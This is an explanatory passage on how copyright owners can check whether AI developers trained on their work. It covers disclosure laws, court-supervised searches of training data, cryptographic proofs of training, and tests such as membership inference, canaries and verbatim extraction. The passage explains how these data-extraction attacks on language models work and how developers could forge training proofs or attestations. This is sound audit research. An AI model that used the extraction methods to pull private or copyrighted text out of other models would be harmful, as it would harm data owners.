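California's AB 2013, in force since 1 January 2026, requires a "high-level" summary on 12 topics, including the sources or owners of the datasets, whether they contain copyrighted or personal material, and when the developer collected them. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers its systems in general and lists public data, partners' data, data from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. Almost any large developer could publish the same list. *The Limits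 of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) compares such rules to the nutrition labels on food. Just as a label gives the amount of sugar but not the farm it came from, these summaries are too general to help an individual owner much.

xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, wants the courts to block even this. It argues that the law compels speech, is too vague, and takes trade secrets without compensation. California replies that the summaries are factual product information and that xAI has not identified a secret it would have to reveal. A federal judge refused to suspend the law in March 2026. An appeal court heard xAI's challenge on 18 November and had not ruled ten days later, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* The law has no penalties of its own, so the state would probably have to enforce it through its general statute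 on unfair competition.

A third bill, AB 412, would have let the photographer ask developers about her own pictures. The last version, the California Legislature's *Generative artificial intelligence* (2026), required developers to accept requests from owners of works registered with the US Copyright Office. A developer would have 30 days to search its training data for exact and substantially similar copies, using fingerprints where appropriate, and send the owner a list of matches. Each day of delay after that would be a separate violation carrying liability of at least $1,000, but the developer would get another 30 days' notice to fix the problem before a suit.

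The main objection was that developers could not comply. EFF (2026), a digital rights group, wrote to legislators about an earlier version that required developers to compile a list of copyrighted works themselves. EFF argued that there is no efficient way to search copyright registrations in bulk. One photograph on a website may be registered and the next one not, and group registrations reveal little about individual pictures. This is a strong argument against making developers find the owners, but a much weaker one against the later version, in which the owner comes forward with a registration number. However, a number does not show what a picture looks like, and the bill did not let developers require a copy good enough to train on. For the search to work, the owner would have had to supply a small preview or a fingerprint.

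Opponents also complained that the bill would punish honest matching errors and that federal copyright law might override it. A Senate committee held the bill on 13 August, and the session has since ended, as WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) confirms. Supporters would have to introduce a new bill.

| Rule | What the photographer could learn | Who checks the answer | Status in late 2026 |
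|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act summary | Kinds of sources, and the largest crawled domains if the provider lists them | The AI Office, which does not check individual works | In force, with fines possible since August |
| AB 2013 | General sources, kinds of data and dates | Nobody routinely, though the state could sue | In force while xAI appeals |
| AB 412 | Which of her registered pictures the developer's search found | The developer, unless she sues | Failed in committee |

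Even AB 412 would have left the search to the developer. An owner who got an empty list could not tell whether the developer had no copies, had used a poor matching program, or had lied.

### Searching the data under a court order

A lawsuit can let people working for a data owner inspect the training data. The *New York Times* sued OpenAI in December 2023 over the use of its articles, and other newspapers followed. In 2024 OpenAI let the newspapers' lawyers and experts search training datasets for the newspapers' articles, using two virtual machines on a system that OpenAI controlled. The experts had to write their own search programs and work out how the datasets were organized.

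On 14 November 2024, OpenAI's engineers erased the programs and search results on one of the machines. They recovered much of the material, but not the folder structure and original file names. The newspapers told the court that without these they could not use the recovered files to establish where OpenAI had used their articles to build its models. The newspapers had spent more than 150 hours on the searches since the start of November. They did not accuse OpenAI of erasing the material deliberately, but argued that OpenAI was better placed to run the searches. OpenAI blamed a change to the machine's settings that the newspapers had requested, and denied that any files were lost.

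The dispute was about one step in tracing an article to a training run. A copy of an article shows that OpenAI had it at some point. The folder containing that copy may show which dataset the article belonged to, and so which training runs could have used it.

The parties to a suit by book authors agreed to even stricter rules. Reviewers had to inspect the data on a computer without internet access in a secured room at OpenAI's office, where they could take notes but not copy the data. Developers have good reason to keep the corpus secret, because it is valuable and contains other people's personal data. But these restrictions slow the search, and an expert who cannot take the data away cannot easily search it again with a better program.

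Experts also cannot search data that the developer no longer has. OpenAI deleted two datasets of books, drawn largely from a pirate library, before it released ChatGPT in 2022, and the authors later fought in court to obtain its internal messages about the deletion. In *Bartz*, by contrast, surviving download records helped produce a $1.5 billion settlement fund.

EFF argues that owners don't need new disclosure laws, since they have brought more than 100 AI copyright suits in the United States and courts have made assumptions in their favor where the facts about training data were unclear. According to the Judiciary Committee's analysis, however, a lawsuit is the only way to find out whether a specific work was used, and many artists have no realistic way to bring one. Both can be right, because large publishers can afford to pay experts for months and a single photographer usually can't.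 The Hungarian publisher's case against Google suggests that owners can't count on courts everywhere to make the same assumptions.

### Fixing the corpus in advance

All these methods rely on data that the developer could have changed before anyone looked. A *commitment* lets anyone detect changes made to the data after the commitment was created. It is a short cryptographic fingerprint of the data and, unlike the fingerprints in a copyright registry, it changes completely if a single bit of the data changes.

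A developer can commit to a whole corpus with a hash tree. A *hash function* H turns any file into a short string, and nobody can feasibly find two files that give the same one. The developer hashes every file, joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, and repeats this until one string is left. For four files it looks like this:

root = H( H( H(f₁), H(f₂) ), H( H(f₃), H(f₄) ) )

The developer publishes the root before training. To prove later that f₁ was in the corpus, it shows f₁, H(f₂), and the combined hash of the other two files, and the auditor recomputes the root. For 5.85 billion files the auditor needs only 33 extra hashes, about a kilobyte. If the developer has sorted the file hashes and the auditor has checked the sorting, the developer can also prove that the photographer's file is absent by showing two neighboring entries that its hash would fall between.

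However, that proves only the absence of one exact file. If a website had resized her picture by one pixel, the copy would have an entirely different hash elsewhere in the list. The commitment also doesn't show whether the developer trained on this corpus. That requires evidence linking the root to the model's weights.

### Replaying parts of a training run

The most direct way to connect a training record to a model is to repeat the training. Shavit (2023) notes in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* that this would take as much computing as the original run and would require the developer to hand over its data. Most proposals therefore involve repeating only parts of the training.

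*Proof-of-Learning* (2021) introduced the basic method. During training the developer saves *checkpoints*, which are copies of the weights at regular intervals, and notes which data it used between them. The auditor picks an interval, loads the checkpoint at its start, trains on the declared data and compares the result with the next checkpoint:

‖W′ − W‖ ≤ tolerance

W is the developer's checkpoint and W′ is the auditor's result. They never match exactly, because processors round and order their calculations slightly differently from run to run. These differences grow with every training step, so the intervals between checkpoints have to be short. The experiments used ResNet-50, an image classifier with about 25 million weights, and 50,000 tiny images. Later researchers found ways to forge checkpoints that passed the auditor's check.

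The tolerance is also a problem for an individual owner, because replacing one of the photographer's pictures with another might change the weights by less than the tolerance.

Choi and colleagues added two defenses against forgery. First, the developer commits in advance to the random seed, the number that determines the starting weights and the order of the data, so it can't search afterwards for a seed that fits a false account of the training. Second, because a model temporarily does better on data it has just seen, the auditor tests each checkpoint on the data that the developer claims to have used shortly before. If the model does no better on that data than on other data, the claim is suspect, and the auditor can rerun that interval of training. Choi and colleagues worked mainly with the smallest version of GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights, and caught all the forgery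 methods then known, although a lie about a few items would probably still go undetected.

*OVIG* (2026), a more recent scheme, has the developer commit to each checkpoint, or saved state, including the *optimizer state*, the running averages that many training programs use to adjust their steps. A run of 100,000 steps with a checkpoint every 100 has 1,000 intervals, and replaying ten of them takes about 1% of the original computing. Storage is a heavier burden. A model with seven billion weights and a common optimizer needs about 84 gigabytes per checkpoint, or 84 terabytes for the whole run. A large company can afford that, but it has to decide to save the checkpoints before training starts.

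### Proving training without showing the data

Replay requires the auditor, or hardware the auditor trusts, to see the data. A *zero-knowledge proof* avoids this by showing that someone did a computation correctly without revealing its private inputs. *ZKBoost* (2026), which applies the idea to a method based on decision trees, sets three requirements for such a proof of training. An honest developer must always be able to produce a valid proof, anyone who produces one must have a dataset from which the stated procedure yields the model, and the proof must reveal nothing about the dataset or the model beyond the commitments.

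In outline, the developer commits to the corpus and the final weights, and writes every multiplication and addition in the training run as an equation. It then produces a short proof that all the equations hold. The auditor can check the proof in much less time than the training took. The check does not rely on sampling, so the developer cannot hide a lie about 200 pictures.

Producing a proof of training takes much longer than checking it. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that training is much harder to prove than a single use of a model because it runs for a long time, involves chance, and builds each step on the one before. Abbaszadeh and colleagues, who built Kaizen, one of the leading systems, reported in 2024 that it took 15 minutes to prove each training step, on 16 pictures, for an image classifier with 10 million weights. The finished proof took up 1.63 megabytes, and an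 auditor could check it in 130 milliseconds. But at 15 minutes a step, a run of 100,000 steps would take almost three years to prove, for a model hundreds of times smaller than an ordinary language model. In September 2026 Liu and Sharma still described most proofs of this kind as restricted to "tiny architectures".

Some newer systems can handle language models because they prove less about training. *ZKPROV* (2025) ties a model to datasets that a recognized authority has signed, without proving the individual training steps. It reports an overhead of under 3.3 seconds for models with up to eight billion weights. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) proves to the auditor that the committed weights reach a stated score on stated text, or that two checkpoints differ in a stated way. A model trained on the declared data would be expected to score well on it, but a good score is not evidence that the developer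 left out the photographer's website, because a model trained on both could score just as well.

A developer could also use *attested hardware* to provide evidence of how a model was trained. The manufacturer builds a secret key into the processor. The processor hashes the training program as it loads and runs it in protected memory. It then signs a statement that this program, given a corpus with this root, produced weights with this hash. An auditor checks the signature against the manufacturer's public key. Because the processor does ordinary training at close to ordinary speed, this is the only one of these methods that might cover every step of a very large run with acceptable overhead. In a 2024 benchmark of Nvidia's H100 processors, the protected mode slowed typical requests to language models of up to 70 billion weights by less than 7%. That figure is for using models. Protection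 may slow training more, because training spreads the work over thousands of processors that constantly exchange data.

Attestation is weaker when the developer owns the machines or rents them from a partner, as is usually the case. In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue demonstrated an attack called TEE.fail. They attached equipment costing under $1,000 to a server's memory and extracted signing keys from protected Intel and AMD systems. With these keys they could forge attestations, including ones that covered Nvidia's processors. An attack that needs physical access is a minor concern for a cloud customer, but here the party under suspicion has that access. Attestation would be more convincing if someone independent kept the machines, or if the hardware were built for this purpose. Liu and Sharma cite a 2026 proposal for such hardware by Peigné and colleagues, which is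 so far a formal sketch.

### The same work in another form

Even if these problems were solved and the photographer received a perfect proof that a committed corpus produced a particular model, she still wouldn't know whether the corpus contains her work. *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026) explicitly leaves this question out of scope. It assumes that the dataset is authentic, excludes attacks in which the developer chooses or forges it, and notes that earlier proofs of training make the same assumption.

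*Crypto x AI* describes ZkAudit, a system that partly solves this problem. The developer first proves that the committed corpus produced the weights. Auditors can later ask for the result of any function computed on that corpus, with a proof that the result is correct. The photographer's auditor could ask how many pictures have a fingerprint close to hers. This would catch the resized copy that a plain commitment misses, without the developer having to show anyone the data. It would improve on AB 412's unsupervised search, though its accuracy would be limited by how well the fingerprint identifies copies.

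A fingerprint would not identify data that had been transformed thoroughly enough. The legal start-up Ross Intelligence wanted to train its research tool on material from Westlaw, a legal database, but Westlaw's owner, Thomson Reuters, refused a license. Ross then bought legal memos in bulk from a third party, which had based them on Westlaw's headnotes, the editors' summaries of points of law. Thomson Reuters sued, and in 2025 a court rejected Ross's fair use defense. Ross has appealed. A truthful record of Ross's corpus would have listed the memos as coming from the supplier, so an auditor would also have needed the supplier's records to connect them to Westlaw.

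The same applies to the generated description of the harbor picture, and to weights inherited from another company's model. In those cases a proof would have to cover every earlier model and dataset, and a single undocumented one would invalidate it. Different training data can sometimes produce the same weights, which is a particular problem for claims about unlearning.

### Models with an open corpus

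A few developers avoid much of this by publishing their training data. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit in Seattle, releases the training data, code and intermediate checkpoints of its OLMo language models. AB 412 would have exempted models trained only on freely available public datasets, since data owners can already check those datasets themselves.

The institute's tool OLMoTrace, which Jiacheng Liu and colleagues described in 2025, searches the corpus while a person uses the model. It looks up word sequences from the model's reply in a sorted index of every position in the training text. It keeps the longest sequences that appear word for word in the corpus, favors rarer ones over common phrases such as "on the other hand", and shows the documents they came from. For OLMo's 32-billion-weight version, the index covered 4.6 trillion *tokens* (words or pieces of words) in 3.2 billion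 documents, and a typical search took about four and a half seconds.

A match proves that the passage is in the published data, but not that the matching document caused the model to write it. The model could have learned the same words from another copy or put them together independently. The search also misses paraphrases and translations. An owner who wants to know whether her essay is in the corpus will find the underlying index more useful than the tracing tool, because she can search it for a distinctive sentence of her own without waiting for the model to repeat it.

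An author has to trust that the published corpus is the one the institute used, but anyone with enough hardware can test this by replaying parts of the training on the published data. No court order or cooperation from the developer is necessary. The drawback is that the institute has to publish other people's writing in bulk, which puts another copy online even when an author objects to the copying.

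## Testing a finished model for traces of particular data

An owner who cannot see the training records can still look for evidence of their data in the model itself. Most research on this kind of testing concerns language models, so suppose the photographer also publishes essays about her pictures and suspects that a developer trained a chatbot on those essays.

### Comparing losses

*Membership inference* is a statistical test of whether a given item was in a model's training data. In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) set out the basic version for classifiers, which sort inputs into categories. They trained a second model to distinguish a classifier's predictions on its training records from its predictions on other records. The test worked on classifiers from Google's and Amazon's commercial services, including one trained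 on hospital discharge records, where merely being in the data is sensitive.

With a language model, the usual starting point is the *loss*, which measures how badly the model predicts a text. The model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the loss averages over the tokens that actually follow:

loss(x) = −(1/n) × [log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + … + log p(xₙ | x₁ … xₙ₋₁)]

Here x is the essay and n is its length in tokens. Training lowers a model's loss on its training texts, so they tend to have a lower loss than comparable texts it wasn't trained on.

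The difficulty lies in finding something comparable. A cliché has a low loss in any model, and a page of chemical formulas has a high one even in a model trained on it. Some tests correct for this crudely, for example by dividing the loss by the size of the text after compression, or by looking only at the least predictable words. A better correction uses a *reference model*, a similar model whose training data did not include the essay:

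score(x) = loss under the reference model − loss under the tested model

A high score means the tested model predicts the essay better than expected. The tester picks a threshold and treats any text that scores above it as training data.

### Why average accuracy misleads

The *true positive rate* is the share of training items that a test correctly flags, and the *false positive rate* is the share of other items that it wrongly flags. Lowering the score threshold for flagging an item raises both. Many papers avoid choosing a threshold by reporting the AUC, the probability that a random training item scores higher than a random item from outside the training data. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1.

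An owner who accuses a developer over one essay needs more than a good average. Suppose a test flags 90% of training items and 10% of others, so that it is right nine times out of ten. Whether a particular accusation is right also depends on π, the share of the tested items that really were in the training data:

share of accusations that are correct = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR)

A test for whether an item was in a model's training data has a true positive rate (TPR), the share of training items it flags, and a false positive rate (FPR), the share of other items it flags by mistake. If a test's TPR is nine times its FPR and 1% of the tested essays were in the training data, only one in 12 flagged essays would be a training item. Researchers therefore now usually also report the TPR at an FPR of 1% or less.

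### Early successes that came from dates

The first tests on large language models seemed to work well, but on WikiMIA, a popular benchmark, one can often identify the training items without consulting a model. WikiMIA used Wikipedia articles from before 2017 as training items and articles from after the start of 2023 as the comparison, and the newer articles describe newer events. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024) told the two groups apart with a simple classifier that only counted words. According to *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), this classifier caught 94.7% of the training items at a false positive rate of 5%, far better than the best published test on WikiMIA.

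Results are much weaker when the two groups of texts are alike. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, ran five tests on the Pythia models, which have up to 12 billion weights and were trained on a public dataset called the Pile. They took their comparison texts from a part of the Pile that the models' makers had held back from training. The AUC stayed below 0.6 for every kind of text except code from GitHub.

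Duan and colleagues give two main reasons. First, developers usually train on such a large corpus only about once, so a single text has little effect on the weights. The tests did work better on models that had gone through their data several times. Second, texts overlap. On average, 32.5% of the seven-word sequences in the held-back Wikipedia articles also occurred somewhere in the training set, which makes the two groups harder to tell apart. When Duan and colleagues changed a few words in training texts, the tests classed them as unused, often more confidently than texts that really were unused. If a website lightly edited the photographer's essay and a developer trained on that version, the tests could miss it in the same way.

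Two benchmarks from 2026 control for such differences more strictly. Because developers shuffle their data before training, Wang and colleagues took a checkpoint from partway through training and compared the texts used before it with those due after it. On Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion weights, none of the six tests they tried did significantly better than chance.

The other benchmark is somewhat more encouraging. *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) matched training texts with texts left out of training by quality, date and vocabulary where possible, and ran 18 tests on OLMo 2 models of up to 32 billion weights. The best tests averaged an AUC of 0.68, but curated math problems, which are far easier to detect than other material, accounted for much of that result. On ordinary pre-training data, the best simple tests reached only about 0.6. Scores rose with model size up to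 13 billion weights and then leveled off, so one cannot assume that training data is easier to detect in the largest models. Deliberately mismatching the two groups of texts changed the AUC of some tests by as much as 0.42.

### Stronger tests and a near-ideal comparison

These weak results could mean that the tests are poor or that there is little to find. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) investigated this by training more than 4,000 models of 10 million to one billion weights and applying one of the strongest known tests, the likelihood ratio attack. For each text, the tester compares the tested model's loss with the losses of two groups of reference models, one trained with the text and one without it, and checks which group it resembles more.

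Even with 128 reference models, the AUC stayed below 0.7 under ordinary training conditions, and for the largest model it was 0.553. In one experiment by Hayes and colleagues, 287 of the 1,000 texts with the strongest evidence of membership had not been in the training data, even though half of all the texts in the experiment had. For many texts, changing only the random seed also reversed the test's result.

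*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) describes an even more direct experiment. The Allen Institute publishes OLMo's training data and the order in which the model received it, so Banaei and colleagues could repeat the last 50 billion tokens of a one-billion-weight model's pre-training with some of the original text replaced. They assembled 7,814 pairs of documents with similar sources, lengths and difficulty, and a coin flip decided which document in each pair to insert. The institute's own model, trained from the same seed without the insertions, served as a better reference than an outsider could normally get.

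Training on a document a single time left a trace. In 85.4% of 4,832 pairs of documents that were new to the model, the inserted document gained more in predictability than its partner. But this average effect was too small and too variable to identify single documents. The AUC was 0.767, and at a false positive rate of 1% the test caught only 3.8% of the inserted documents. A refined score that accounts for random variation within each document raised this to 8.8%. Tests without a reference model never caught more than 1.6%.

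How easily a document can be detected depends on its source and, even more, on how often it is repeated. With a separate threshold for each source, the basic score detected 52% of the short posts from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, but only 5.5% of the scientific papers. The detection rate for papers was 6% when they were inserted once, 14% when inserted twice, 41% at four times and 79% at eight. These rates are rough, because there were only about 100 pairs at each level. Still, an essay that dozens of blogs have reposted should be much easier to detect than one that exists only on its author's site.

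The traces also fade. Documents inserted early kept at most 21% of their initial effect by the end of the run. But the later training that turned the model into a chatbot left 89% of the average effect in place, so developers cannot count on that stage to remove the evidence.

### The missing model

In the OLMo experiment, the researchers knew the false positive rate because they had placed the documents themselves. Nobody outside the company can know a commercial model's false positive rate this way. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that ordinary membership inference is therefore useless as proof.

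Zhang and colleagues start by defining the false positive rate of an accusation as the probability that the test would have flagged the photographer's essay if the developer had trained the same model without it. Estimating this rate requires training such models and running the test on them. An outsider doesn't know the rest of the training data or the exact procedure, and couldn't afford the training. People therefore use substitutes, and Zhang and colleagues find a flaw in each.

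The simplest substitute is a set of essays that the photographer wrote after the developer finished collecting data, but these differ from the older ones in date and perhaps in style. Even a perfectly matched set only measures how often the test flags *other* essays. If her old essay is unusually predictable, the test may flag it in any model, and a hundred newer essays that pass will not show this.

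She could narrow the gap by comparing essays from just before and just after the cutoff date. But the developer may have copied her site a year before the official cutoff. Neither group would then be in the training data, and the test would miss the older essays that were. Official cutoff dates are also unreliable, because some developers keep adding newer material.

A third possibility is to compare how well the model predicts the author's published essay with how well it predicts her unpublished drafts. But a finished essay usually differs from its drafts in quality, and once it is published, other web pages can quote or discuss it. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J. K. Rowling had picked her hero's name at random and could as easily have written about "Leo Osborne". A model trained on Wikipedia and fan sites, but not on the novels, would still predict the Harry Potter version far better.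 A chatbot's ability to summarize a book, which some authors have offered as evidence in court, is likewise poor proof that its developer used the book, because the chatbot could have learned the plot from reviews.

The OLMo experiment supports this concern about related material. Scientific papers that Banaei and colleagues never inserted also became more predictable to the model, because it had trained on similar papers. This shift was almost twice as large as the extra effect of inserting a particular paper. Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, had already found that tests often wrongly flag items that closely resemble training data. They also described how an accused company could use these errors to discredit an auditor before a judge or jury.

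The missing reference model may sometimes be obtainable. Banaei and colleagues also tried one trained on the same data as the institute's model but in a different order, and it kept 92% of the ideal reference's advantage over chance. A court could in principle order a developer to train such a model, though at commercial scale this would cost about as much as the original run. It would also not help much with a single essay, since Banaei and colleagues' test missed more than 90% of the documents even with the reference model and a known error rate. A test with an unknown error rate may be more useful earlier in a dispute, as a reason to ask for the training records.

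### Testing many items together

*Dataset inference* combines the scores of many items to test whether the developer used a whole collection, since evidence that is too weak for one essay can be strong for the collection. *LLM Dataset Inference* (2024) proposes a version in which a writer asks a trusted arbiter, such as a law enforcement body, to obtain enough access to the model to see its probabilities and run the test. Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024) argue in *Scaling Up Membership Inference* that membership inference works on language models only when the tester presents many documents together.

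The reason is that the effects of training add up while random variation partly cancels out. Let d be the average difference between a used document and its unused partner, divided by the standard deviation of those differences. The number of pairs needed for an 80% chance of detection, at a false positive rate of 5%, is roughly

m ≈ ((1.645 + 0.842) / d)²

The two constants come from the normal distribution, one for each of the chosen rates. Banaei and colleagues measured d = 0.71 with their ideal reference, which means 13 pairs are needed. They needed 87 pairs when the reference was the checkpoint from before the final stage, which anyone can download.

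A photographer with 100 essays might therefore have a case if she also has 100 comparable essays that the developer could not have used. If the two sets are not comparable, adding more essays would only make a wrong answer look more certain. When Banaei and colleagues compared 13 scientific papers that they had never inserted into the training data with unused StackExchange posts, the test wrongly concluded that the model had trained on the papers in more than 99.9% of trials.

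Many commercial services also hide the probabilities that these tests need and return only text. *Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM* (2025) offers a method that doesn't need them, but it can fail if the developer used less than half of the collection. *Hey, That's My Data!* (2025) instead fine-tunes the model on part of the collection. The model's replies to the rest then change more if that material was in its original training data. This method works only if the service lets customers fine-tune the model.

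### Planting a random string

Owners can avoid the missing-model problem if they prepare before they publish. Suppose the photographer generates 1,000 random strings of the same length and format and picks one at random to be her canary. She hides the canary in the code of her essay's web page, where crawlers will copy it but readers won't see it, and keeps the other 999 strings private. When the chatbot comes out, she measures its loss on all 1,000 strings and finds that the canary has the lowest.

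If the developer never used her page, nothing connects the model to the string she drew. Any of the 1,000 was equally likely to be the published one, so the canary would come first by chance only once in 1,000 times. More generally, if she drew from N strings and decides in advance to accept any rank from 1 to k,

false positive rate ≤ k / N

Zhang and colleagues prove that this holds for any model, however it was built. The proof uses the randomness of the owner's draw, which she controls, so she does not need to repeat the developer's training. It requires that she really drew the string at random and that publishing it had no other effect on the web. A hidden string of gibberish meets the second condition because nobody else writes about it.

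The one in 1,000 figure applies to one test of one model. If she tests 50 models that were not trained on her essays, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 5%. If 1,000 owners each test the same model, and it was trained on none of their data, on average one of them will find her canary ranked first. Using more candidate strings or a second canary would make false alarms less likely. If she draws a separate canary for each of two essays, the chance that both rank first by coincidence is one in a million.

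A judge would also have to trust that the draw was honest. A dishonest owner could wait until the model is trained, measure its loss on the published string, and then invent 999 alternatives with higher loss. The photographer can prevent this by publishing a commitment to the full list before the essay appears, just as a developer can commit to a corpus.

The test is much better at avoiding false accusations than at catching actual use. A string that occurs once among trillions of tokens may leave no measurable trace. In *Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks*, Wei, Wang and Jia (2024) studied random strings spread over several documents, and a subtler method that replaces some letters with look-alike characters. They also tested BLOOM, a model with 176 billion weights, on hashes that happened to be in its training data, and reliably detected those that occurred at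 least 90 times. They found that the signal weakens as the training set grows, but stays strong if the model grows too.

Developers routinely remove duplicate text, which may eliminate most of the canary's 90 copies. They may also filter out gibberish, so *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models* (2024) uses generated sentences that can pass for clumsy human writing, such as one about "the time between New Year's and Easter". *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) discusses "fuzzy" traps, whose copies differ slightly so that deduplication is less likely to catch them. It argues that a filter strict enough to remove natural-looking traps would probably also harm the model, but acknowledges that a developer who knows about the traps could target them. The k / N guarantee still holds only if the owner drew the trap at random from a set of equally plausible sentences.

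### Watermarked text and accidental canaries

A *text watermark* spreads the signal over the whole essay. A secret key divides the vocabulary into a "green" and a "red" list, and software rewords the essay to use green words more often than chance would produce. A model that learns from enough of this text also favors green words, so the owner can count green words in the model's replies without access to its probabilities. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a passage with 28 green words where about nine would be expected, a result with a probability of about 7 × 10⁻¹⁴ by chance.

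Zhang and colleagues cite work that detected watermarks covering as little as 5% of the training text. If a company suspects a competitor of fine-tuning a model on its manuals, the manuals could realistically make up that share, but one essayist's work could not in a corpus of trillions of tokens. *Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection* (2026) presents a method that guarantees a limit on false positives using only the model's outputs, but its experiments on four models also concern fine-tuning. A writer may also object to watermarking because it lets software choose her words.

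None of these methods can be applied to text that is already online. *Natural Identifiers for Privacy and Data Audits in Large Language Models* (Rossi, Marek and colleagues, 2026) describes a partial solution. Some web pages already contain random strings put there for other purposes, such as hashes, shortened web addresses and cryptocurrency wallet addresses. Because the format is known, an auditor can generate as many alternatives as needed and treat the original string as a canary.

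Rossi and colleagues used 100 identifiers per collection and generated 127 alternatives for each identifier. If a collection was not in the training data, each of its identifiers should be equally likely to rank anywhere among its alternatives. On three Pythia models and one OLMo model, the test detected every collection that had been in the training data, and each result had less than a 1% probability of arising by chance. The test produced no false positives on held-out data, but the researchers ran only seven such checks. False positives did appear when they generated alternatives in a slightly wrong format.

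The method works better on code repositories and programmers' forums, which contain many such strings, than on essays about photography. If a hash appears on several websites, a positive result shows that the string was in the training data, but not that the developer copied it from the collection in dispute.

### Getting the text back out

The most persuasive evidence is the model reproducing the owner's work. In an *extraction* test, the tester enters the opening of an essay and checks whether the model continues it word for word. Newspapers and other plaintiffs have relied on reproduced passages in court. The test doesn't need a reference model, because a model is extremely unlikely to produce a long, unpredictable passage by coincidence.

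Zhang and colleagues put this in the same terms as the canary test. If a tester tries P prompts, and U continuations were about equally plausible, the false positive rate is at most roughly P / U. If the model reproduces 50 tokens exactly, and each token had only two equally plausible choices, there were 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, possible continuations. Even after 1,000 prompts, the probability of a coincidental match would be about one in a trillion. The estimate fails if the prompt contains the answer or the text is predictable, as with a counting sequence.

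Unlike the other tests, extraction also shows that the model has memorized the passage and that a user can get it out again. This matters to an owner who mainly objects to copies of her work appearing in outputs. The experiments on image generators showed that extraction can work for pictures too. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) applies the method to books and commercial systems. As with OLMoTrace, a match does not show which copy of the text the model learned from.

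Most training data cannot be extracted from a finished model. Hayes and colleagues tried to extract the 713 texts that their test had correctly flagged as training data, and could not extract any of them with meaningful probability. They calculated that even the easiest one would take about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success. An owner who relies on extraction will therefore miss nearly all uses of ordinary, rarely repeated text.

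### When the tests find nothing

An owner can show, with a defensible error rate, that a developer used a text if the canary planted in it ranks first among the strings tested or the model reproduces a long passage verbatim. If the photographer finds neither, she has learned very little. The developer may have copied her essays before she planted anything, removed the canary as a duplicate, or trained on the essays so early in the run that the trace faded. The service may also hide the probabilities she needs to rank her strings.

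This limits how well an auditor can use the tests to confirm that a developer honored an opt-out or later unlearned data. A developer that left the essays out will almost never fail the canary test, but one that used them can easily pass, so the test is complete but not sound, in the terms used earlier.

The OLMo figures suggest how weak the evidence from a negative result can be. Suppose the photographer thinks it equally likely that a developer did or did not use a particular essay. She runs the basic test with the ideal reference model, at a false positive rate of 1% and a detection rate of 3.8%, and gets a negative result. The probability that the developer used her essay falls from 50% to about 49%. If the developer would have included the essay eight times, and the detection rate were 79%, a negative result would still leave the probability at about 18%.

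## Deleting a model or retraining it without the data

An owner with good evidence that a developer used her work may want the model deleted, or replaced with one trained without it. Courts and regulators have acted against models on two grounds. In some cases, the argument was that the weights contain the data, so keeping the model means keeping a copy. In others, a company had to give up a model because it had built the model with data it should not have had, whether or not anyone could extract that data.

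### When the weights count as a copy

European courts disagree about whether a model's weights can count as a copy of the works it was trained on. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters in Germany, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine songs that ChatGPT had reproduced in response to simple prompts. On 11 November 2025 the Munich Regional Court held that memorizing lyrics inside a model can amount to reproduction under copyright law, according to RAUE (2026), the law firm that represents GEMA. EU law gives owners control over reproduction "by any means and in any form", which could cover a copy that exists only as numbers. OpenAI's appeal was still pending in August 2026, according to Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI* (2026).

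A week before the Munich ruling, the High Court in London decided the other way in Getty's case against Stability AI. The training took place outside Britain, so Getty argued that the model was itself an "infringing copy" that Stability had brought into the country. The judge accepted that an infringing copy could be intangible, but held that a model that has never stored the pictures is not one. Getty has taken the case to the Court of Appeal, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*.

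The two rulings are less contradictory than they look because the courts had different evidence. GEMA could show that the model output lyrics, while Getty had no evidence that Stable Diffusion had memorized any of the works in its suit.

The Munich court extended its reasoning on 31 July 2026, when it ruled for GEMA against Suno, a music-generation company, in a case about six songs. Suno argued that its models held only statistical relationships, but the court found that the songs were in the model in a legally relevant sense because the model could generate substantially similar music. The court compared the model to JPEG and MP3 files, which also store an imperfect version of a work (The Freelance, *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright*, 2026).

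Freshfields' *AI Training & Copyright Part 3* (2026), a law firm's critical commentary, reports that GEMA put the entire lyrics into its prompts, sometimes with a description of the style. GEMA needed between four and 176 attempts with the same prompt to generate the versions of the music it relied on. Freshfields doubts that one result in 176 proves the model contains a copy. But the number of attempts matters less than how likely a model would be to produce the same melody by coincidence. For a long passage of text, that probability is minute and remains so over 176 attempts. Nobody has estimated it for a tune that only has to be "similar", in a genre full of stock phrases. The court did not appoint an independent expert on the technology or the music.

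The court prohibited Suno from using the six songs for training in the United States, storing them in the model's parameters in Germany, offering a model there that embodies them, and generating infringing versions. Each breach carries a 250,000 euro penalty, according to PPC Land's *Suno loses GEMA case as Munich court sets 250,000 euro penalty*. Published accounts differ on whether the court found that merely offering the model communicates the songs to the public. TechnoLlama's *GEMA v Suno another landmark AI copyright case from Germany*, a legal scholar's commentary, states that the court rejected this claim by GEMA, but a law firm's summary quoted in The Freelance lists it among the infringements. The judgment is not final.

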